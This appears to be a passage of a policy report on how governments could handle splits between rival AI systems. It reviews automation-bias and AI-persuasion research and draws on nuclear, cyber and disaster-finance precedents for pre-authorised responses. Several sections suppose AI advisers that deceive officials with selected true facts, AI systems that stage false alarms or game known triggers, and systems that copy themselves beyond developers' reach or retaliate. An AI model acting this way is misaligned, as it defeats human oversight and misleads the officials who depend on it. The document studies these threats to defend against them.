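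Sharing only a maker is less dangerous but still risky, because two models that learned from similar data may have the same blind spots, and an intruder in the company's computers could alter the adviser through a routine update. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue, without presenting measurements, that armed forces using similar AI lose the variety of judgement that helps them recognise deception and surprise.

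An adviser closely related to A could have one advantage, since it might be unusually good at predicting what A will do. Officials could ask it for predictions, which they can later compare with events, and ask an unrelated adviser how to respond to the predictions.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) ran the largest of these experiments on security decisions, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Each person did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

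After receiving a recommendation, people changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate of changing was 19 per cent for the people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those with moderate familiarity, and 22 per cent for the most familiar. A little familiarity may therefore make people overconfident in AI. Some people changed a wrong answer to a right one, so these figures do not measure mistakes directly.

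Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their mistakes with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, AI advice led the cadets to abandon a correct answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

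Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task in practice, and the two groups took part three years apart. The cadets also paid more attention to an adviser's record. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the adviser is honest, but it would give a disloyal one a reason to behave well until an important decision.

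*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

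Those 12 errors gave the radiologists several chances to become suspicious, but officials would have no such chance with an adviser that was right for a year and then wrong once. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

One trial in real clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without AI-prepared assessments, and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment. The doctors were evidently not copying the AI wholesale. But the trial compared general patterns, so it could have missed a few cases in which a doctor followed bad advice. In a rivalry among AI systems, one such mistake could be enough to lose an opportunity.

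### How much time pressure matters

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) directly tested how time pressure affects the influence of AI advice on people's assessments in pathology, the study of diseased tissue. Among 28 participants, the average score for that influence rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds, although those rounds also hid more of the aircraft.

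These effects are modest. People in a hurry relied on the advice somewhat more, but they did not simply hand over the decision. The delegation trap requires a stronger effect, which might develop over time. A rivalry between AI systems could keep officials under pressure for months, and each piece of good advice they accepted unchecked would give them less reason to check the next.

Effort may matter as well as time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors if a correction took extra work. Even with a week to decide, an official might skip a check that meant telephoning four agencies.

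There is less evidence about what people miss when an AI adviser fails to flag it. Kahn and colleagues could not measure these errors of omission because people could change their answers only after receiving advice. The safety report notes that people in aviation and monitoring jobs have overlooked problems that older automated systems failed to flag. Staff who reportedly expected the Maven system to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike may have made the same mistake. To measure such errors, an experiment on AI rivalry would need to include openings that the adviser deliberately does not mention.

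### Whether an adviser could talk officials into a choice

An adviser could also argue for one side, and AI now does this more persuasively than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. On British policy questions, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers.

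Much of AI's advantage came from speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held AI to human length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. With those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which partners were making things up.

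Officials could therefore make an adviser less persuasive by slowing only its conversations with them. Ten short messages at the debaters' pace would take about 16 minutes, a small part of even a 14.4-hour window. The adviser could still monitor the rivals at full speed. The slowed adviser would still be as persuasive as a good debater, which is a risk if it is on the wrong side.

Covert persuasion over a longer period seems much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of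 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

An AI adviser that occasionally hinted that B was untrustworthy would probably achieve little, but a briefing just before the decision would be more dangerous. Velez and colleagues think experiments overstate the threat to democracy because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no sign in the real world of the large effects seen in studies. This is reassuring about voters, who can ignore a chatbot, but less so about officials, who would ask an AI adviser for its opinion.

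The effects also fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, typically ten months later, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would come too late for an official who had signed away a power station on the day of the briefing.

A choice between unfamiliar options may be easier to influence than a settled opinion. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search page or an AI assistant. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. On the search page, which placed those books near the top, 22 per cent of people chose one. When the assistant argued for them, 61 per cent did. When it also tried to hide its purpose, 41 per cent did, and only about 15 per cent of people noticed any bias.

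Listing the sponsored books first in the chat, without arguing for them, had little effect. An adviser might therefore gain little by reordering a list that officials read in full, and might need to leave something out or argue for its favourite to influence them. Choosing a free e-book is trivial, and officials deciding which AI system to support would presumably take more care, though they too would know the options mainly through the adviser.

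### Telling people that the adviser may be biased

Warnings work better when they reveal what an AI is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot. Some saw no notice, some saw a label identifying it as AI, and some saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose. The table compares their results with those of Salvi and colleagues, who told some people that the assistant would promote certain books and labelled those books.

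| What people learned | Influence without the warning | Influence with it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| Its aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Which books it promotes (Salvi and colleagues) | 61% chose one | 56% chose one |

The last difference is small enough to be due to chance. The AI label probably failed because nearly everyone already knew what they were talking to. It may also matter that people argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to an AI but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI saw little point in trying to change its mind, so they argued back less and it persuaded them more. Officials could assign someone to argue against every recommendation.

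A rival's adviser would not publish its real instructions, so officials would usually have only suspicions about it. Suspicion can also do harm. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party, which reduced its influence by 28 per cent. But the chatbot was correcting misconceptions about economic policy, so the warning helped to preserve them. A rival could use similar warnings to discredit an honest adviser.

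### Why three advisers may be little better than one

A government could consult several advisers and act when they agree. Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a quarrel between A and B is genuine, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, and all three are right with probability 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. When they agree, they are wrong about one time in 730.

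Now suppose that a shared blind spot makes all three advisers wrong together in 8 per cent of cases. In the other 92 per cent, each is independently wrong about 2.2 per cent of the time, so each still has an overall error rate of 10 per cent. When all three agree, they are wrong about one time in 12, only slightly better than the one in 10 for a single adviser.

The advisers' individual records would look the same in both situations, so officials would have to give all three advisers the same test questions and check whether the advisers got the same ones wrong. The questions should include staged quarrels, because advisers that make different mistakes about ordinary events might still all fail to detect the same deception.

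Evidence from a source other than the advisers may help more than a fourth opinion. An electricity meter reading or a call from an engineer at A's data centre is less likely to be wrong in the same way as the advisers, provided that it doesn't pass through the same computers as their advice.

Requiring agreement also lets an adviser loyal to A block a response without convincing anyone, because it could disagree with the others until the window closed. A majority rule would prevent this, but two compromised advisers could then outvote an honest one.

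### Evidence, practice and limits

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias in medicine and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more to advice that is harder to check. An AI adviser could exploit this by giving more reasons than people can check. One of the AI conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study contained 37 claims. Checking them at two minutes each would take 74 minutes, while the typical conversation took 14 minutes.

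A better rule would make the adviser name the two or three facts its recommendation depends on, and say where a person could check each one without its help. If it recommends making A an offer because A has lost its electricity supply, an official can call the grid operator. This would not work for some claims, such as that A will keep its promise, because no outside source can confirm them.

Requiring an AI adviser to be accurate helps if humans control it. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that AI could substantially raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories. Instructing it to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people, and later corrections reversed the false beliefs. However, a disloyal adviser might ignore such an instruction,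 and even if it complied, it could still mislead officials by carefully selecting true facts.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend that armed forces regularly challenge AI recommendations and keep a way to work without AI. The evidence that practice helps is indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, each additional practice round people got right made them about 1 percentage point less likely to change their answer after AI advice. But skill did not protect the experienced radiologists nearly enough. Practice without AI may be most useful for showing officials how long they would need to decide if they had to reject the AI's advice altogether.

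Governments can also limit which actions they take on an adviser's word alone. A report from the adviser might be enough to call a meeting, or to supply A with electricity for one day. Handing over a chip plant would need evidence from another source. Governments should also limit the total, or the adviser could recommend a one-day supply thirty times in a row. Such limits reduce the damage from bad advice but don't help when the adviser never mentions an opening.

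### The cost of refusing advice

People can fail to benefit from good advice because they distrust it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites more recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more when they also learn how to use AI.

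Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it counts everyone who kept their first answer. Judging by the number of trials, that seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice. But the crew of the *Vincennes* did reject correct information, and people died as a result.

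Whether officials should use an adviser they do not fully trust depends on how much harm it could do. Suppose, using invented figures, that they would use 20 of every 100 openings on their own. With an adviser, they respond in time to 60, but in 15 of those it misleads them into a harmful action. That leaves 45 openings they benefit from, 25 more than without the adviser. The adviser is worth having if the average mistake does less than about 1.7 times (25 ÷ 15) as much harm as the average opening does good. This is why limits on irreversible actions matter so much. An adviser that can at worst waste a day's electricity may be worth using even if officials do not fully trust it.

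A well-tested adviser could also give people more time to think. In the earlier example of a broken alliance, a 10-day response was too slow for a window of 8.3 days. If an adviser detected the break within an hour instead of four days, officials would have about two days to spare for checking its report with the grid operator and hearing the case against its recommendation. If the window were 14.4 hours, they would not have time to agree on an offer even if they learned of the break instantly. Unless they had settled the terms beforehand, they would have to let the adviser choose the offer or miss the opportunity.

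## Evidence from responses authorised in advance

Officials could use a 14.4-hour opening only if they had settled their response before it began. A pre-authorised response is an action that officials approve in advance, for someone to take when a stated condition is met. Governments have prepared such responses to nuclear attacks, cyber threats and floods. Some could work within minutes, but one paid out only after a pandemic had lasted more than three months.

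### Five things to settle beforehand

Suppose a government wants to be ready in case A and B end their alliance and A loses the electricity that B supplies. Officials would have to settle five things:

- the trigger, such as an hour without B's electricity at A's main data centre
- the proof required, such as a reading from the grid operator's meter and a call from an engineer at the site
- the action, such as offering A 24 hours of electricity if it admits two inspectors
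- who may stop it, such as the energy minister or either of two deputies
- the expiry date, such as six months from now unless the cabinet renews the plan

Approving the offer in advance removes only the five days of discussion from the original 10-day response. Officials would still need four days to notice the break and one to deliver the offer, far too long for a 14.4-hour window. But a meter they have already chosen to watch could reveal the break in an hour. If confirmation takes two more hours and connecting the supply takes three, the whole response takes six. Choosing the meter and the required proof beforehand cuts the four days to three hours. That saves 93 hours, not much less than the 120 saved by approving the offer.

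This plan resembles a standing offer, but humans make the offer only when they detect the break, so B cannot read the terms beforehand.

Real plans have varied widely in speed. The delays for the three nuclear plans in the table are estimates, because nobody ever carried the plans out.

| Plan | Trigger | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's nuclear instructions, 1950s | Major attack, with no time or no way to reach the president | Minutes | No use |
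| British letters of last resort | A nuclear attack has destroyed the government | Possibly days | No use |
| Soviet Perimeter system, 1980s | Nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and no contact with leaders | Probably under an hour | No use |
| US cyber delegation, 2018 | Urgent operation within set limits | Secret | Russian company offline on election day |
| UN flood money, Bangladesh, 2020 | Forecast of severe flooding | Money released before the peak | Fewer families went a day without food |
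| World Bank pandemic bonds, COVID-19 | At least 12 weeks of a growing outbreak in several countries | 108 days | $196 million for 64 countries |

### Nuclear orders for when leaders are out of reach

In the 1950s, President Eisenhower gave a few senior commanders authority to use nuclear weapons if they came under attack and could not reach him in time. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how the policy grew from air defence over American territory to cover responses to several kinds of major attack. The instructions ruled out a nuclear response to a minor clash by listing the attacks that qualified, such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States or a major assault on a large American force abroad.

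The instructions covered the other four parts too. Strategic Air Command could use its authority only if it had confirmed a nuclear attack through procedures the president had approved and could not contact the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. A 1957 draft, which the website President and the Bomb summarises in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the president at once. The Atlantic commander had to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching the target area, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor.

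Eisenhower reviewed the drafts repeatedly because he feared that a commander might assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". But the final wording mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks on American forces abroad from conventional ones. Because of this wording, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war if Soviet-bloc tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany. Burr notes that this fitted Eisenhower's ideas about deterrence, despite his reservations.

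Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. The commander may open it only after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the government and killed the prime minister and a chosen deputy. The commander can spend days confirming this, and one reported check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The letter may order retaliation, forbid it, leave the choice to the commander or put the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

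The Soviet Perimeter system could also give people more time. People who worked on it say that leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the leadership had failed, officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Accounts differ on how automatic the system was. The Soviet government kept it secret, so it did little to deter anyone.

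Standing orders for engineers to run a water network by hand could similarly take the pressure out of an ultimatum like C's.

### Cyber operations since 2018

Under an American policy from 2012, several agencies had to review major cyberattacks, and the president had to approve those with serious consequences. In August 2018, President Trump replaced it with a classified policy that let him delegate well-defined authority to the defence secretary for urgent operations. On 6 November, the day of the midterm elections, US Cyber Command cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread political disinformation. Newspapers reported the operation the following February and described it as a use of the new powers.

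The outage seems to have been brief, and there is no public evidence of how much disinformation it prevented or how much time the delegation saved. Delegating authority is still useful for openings that nobody can describe in advance. Eisenhower had to list the attacks that would justify a response, whereas the 2018 policy set out who could decide and within what limits. A government could similarly let one official spend up to a fixed sum to exploit any promising split between AI systems. That official could act on a split that no planner had imagined, but would still need time to think about it.

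### Disaster money that came early and money that came late

In July 2020, the United Nations paid for flood relief in Bangladesh before the worst of the flood. It had already agreed with aid agencies on what they would do and which forecasts would trigger the funding. A forecast about ten days ahead of the flood would start preparations, and a more certain one about five days ahead would start the aid. The forecasts first met the plan's conditions on 4 July, and the UN's emergency fund released 5.2 million dollars. More than 23,000 households along the Jamuna river received about 53 dollars each.

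Economists later compared these families with similar ones that the programme had not reached. Families that received the money were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds were much slower. Investors bought 320 million dollars of them in 2017 and, in return for high interest, agreed to lose some of their money to poor countries if a serious outbreak occurred. A coronavirus outbreak qualified only if it was at least 12 weeks old, had killed people in more than one country and was still growing. On 17 April 2020, 108 days after the WHO learned of the first cases, analysts confirmed that COVID-19 met every condition. By then the disease had killed more than 140,000 people. The bonds had also paid nothing for an Ebola epidemic that killed over 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because too few died in any second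 country.

The designers of the two schemes faced different problems. River levels upstream give several days' warning of a flood, but pandemics are harder to forecast. Investors also wanted strict conditions because they could not get their money back after a false alarm. The UN could accept a less certain trigger, partly because a mistaken payment would still have given 53 dollars to a poor family.

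### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a government checks every day for signs that two AI systems have fallen out, and that the check gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days. That makes 365 × 0.01 = 3.65 false alarms a year. If real openings come once every two years and the check catches 90 per cent of them, it gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 correct alarms a year. The share of alarms that are real is

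0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 3.65) = about 11 per cent.

Officials would therefore respond to about eight false alarms for every real one. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if a mistaken response costs less than about 12 per cent (0.45 ÷ 3.65) of what a successful one gains. If using an opening is worth 100 million dollars to humans, they can lose up to about 12 million dollars on each false alarm. A day's electricity would probably fall below that limit, while handing over a chip plant would exceed it.

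A stricter check does not remove the problem. If it cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent of days but caught only half of all openings, about 41 per cent of its alarms would be real, but humans would miss the other half of the openings. The designers of the pandemic bonds made a similar choice.

It is usually better to keep a sensitive alarm and make the first action minor and reversible. The first alarm might only wake the right officials and have the utility reserve some power. Eisenhower's bombers suited this approach because, unlike missiles, they could be recalled.

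Staff who have got out of bed for eight false alarms may respond more slowly to the ninth alarm, even if each response requires few resources. Exercises could help to maintain their speed, but the government would have to run them often enough for people to remember their tasks.

### Rivals that know the trigger

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent assumes that mistakes happen by chance. AI systems that knew the trigger could deliberately cause false alarms or avoid setting it off. If the trigger were an hour without B's electricity, B could pressure A without alerting anyone by cutting the supply for 59 minutes at a time. Or A and B could stage a longer cut to see how humans respond. If they staged one a month, only 0.45 of about 16 alarms a year, or less than 3 per cent, would be real.

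More dangerously, one system could use the plan against another. For example, C could fake an attack by D so that a grid operator cuts off D's power. In *Untying the OODA Loop*, an essay for the US Army War College, White (2026) similarly warns that an enemy can deceive systems that act as soon as a prediction reaches a set level of confidence. White wants commanders to set strict thresholds, stress-test the software and build in automatic halts, all before any fighting starts.

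Humans could keep the trigger secret. Eisenhower insisted that only six or seven top commanders read his instructions, and their existence did not become public until the early 1980s. But secrecy also kept out people who might have questioned the wording, and a threat can't deter rivals who don't know about it. Britain avoids part of this problem because the letters are publicly known to exist and only their contents are secret. An AI system might still steal the plan from a government computer, or work out the trigger after watching humans respond a few times.

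Another defence is to vary the trigger, such as by randomly choosing a new limit between 30 minutes and three hours each week. B could then no longer rely on a 59-minute cut staying below the limit. But humans would lose up to two extra hours in some weeks, and shorter limits would produce more false alarms in others. The engineers would also find it harder to practise a routine whose rules kept changing.

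Requiring several signals can help much more. Suppose a government has three independent checks, each with the same 1 per cent false alarm rate and 90 per cent detection rate, and acts only when at least two raise an alarm on the same day. False alarms would coincide on about 0.03 per cent of days, or once in nine years, and the government would still detect 97 per cent of real openings. About 82 per cent of the alarms it acted on would be real, compared with 11 per cent for a single check.

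That large improvement depends on the three checks failing independently. A rival that had broken into two of them could still set off the plan whenever it liked. The government would also have to pay for three sets of monitors and wait for a second one to respond, which could take too long if one of them were a person driving to a power station. When the opening is short, a reasonable compromise would be to start the cheapest step on one signal and require a second before doing anything that harms either system.

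### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a threat that works somewhat like a pre-authorised response. They expect that rivals would sabotage a state that was about to gain overwhelming power through AI or lose control of an AI system, so a state that knows this should hold back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

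The action is a ladder of increasingly serious steps:

1. Spies collect information about the rival's project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage its training runs or chips.
3. Open cyberattacks hit its data centres or their power plants.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy those sites.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is probably unnecessary, and that states already live under this threat whether or not they choose it. To keep the threat from causing a war by mistake, they recommend that states explain the escalation ladder to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

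The AI blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks the idea is worth preparing but doubts that it is already in force. For it to be in force, every state would have to be confident that at least one other major power takes superintelligence seriously, that a rival would try to stop its project, and that the attempt would either succeed or escalate to total war. States have often failed to carry out threats of this kind, and North Korea built nuclear weapons because it judged correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it. It is also much harder to tell when an AI project has become intolerable than to tell when a state has tested a nuclear weapon. A state might hide its project, and sabotage might delay it by only a few months.

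The trigger is the weakest part of the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count defining thresholds among the problems with no neat technical solution. A state may act too late if it waits for certainty, or start a war over a harmless data centre if it acts on suspicion.

MAIM is mainly meant to stop states from building uncontrollable AI systems, so most of its effect would come before any rivalry among such systems began. Parts of it might still be useful afterwards. If sabotage weakened the leading AI system for two months, humans who needed 10 days to respond would have plenty of time, even though a delay of a few months may be short in a race between states. But the leading system might retaliate, or copy itself to machines that the saboteurs had not found. Weakening it could also let an equally hostile system win.

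### Emergency powers over AI companies

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to block access to two new Anthropic models. Anthropic said the government had learned of a way round one model's safeguards. The order covered only foreign nationals, as Roll Call reports in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

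The government could therefore act without a new law, but nobody had prepared a way to do it precisely. A plan to cut off one AI system's computing power could have the same problem unless the operator had worked out, before the order came, how to separate that system's work from a hospital's.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced that July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A company that ignored a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill specifies the possible actions and who can order them, but it leaves most of the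 conditions for acting to be set later, because the government's cybersecurity agency would decide which models and incidents the law covered.

Three broader bills had been made public by early December 2026, but none had become law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model. Its co-sponsor says this power is meant for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The power would be available almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Those measures include placing government evaluators inside AI companies, who might supply the proof that an emergency order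 needs.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so slow officials would delay the release. An emergency power, by contrast, leaves a dangerous model running until someone orders a halt. Requiring approval therefore works better when institutions are slow, though it also delays harmless models.

All these powers apply to companies. The fine would not deter an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's computers, and the developer might no longer control any running copy that it could switch off. Emergency plans for this would need to include the operators of data centres, power grids and networks, because they might still be able to cut off the machines running the system. Their staff would also need a way to recognise a genuine order, since a rival AI system could send a false one.

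Many people in the industry want such tools ready in advance. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the government could already require American companies to slow down at short notice, but that preparation would still help.

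### Delay as a way to buy time

Slowing AI development would give humans more time to write plans, test alarms and train staff before any rivalry began. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no incident had prompted the delay.

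Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the postponement. The company's other research continues during the delay, so it can still find better methods for the next training run. The table compares this estimate with those for other measures that the AI Futures Project has modelled.

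| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay at one company | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15% limit on computing power for making AI more capable | An explosion in AI capabilities | About a year |

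The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In their example, a company devotes 64 per cent of its computing power to making AI more capable, so the limit would cut that work by about three-quarters. They do not think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting. All these figures are uncertain. The waiting-period estimates assume that the rule applies to every improved model throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

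The six-week delay is meant to do more than affect capabilities. If Anthropic used the time to make its models harder to steal, it could reduce the chance that one of them ends up outside human control. Three days might be enough for a government to practise a response it had already written, but not to write one and get several agencies to agree to it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if those talks fail. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Outsiders cannot see a change of belief, so they could rely on that promise more easily if the company named a test result that would trigger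 the halt and someone outside the company who could confirm it.
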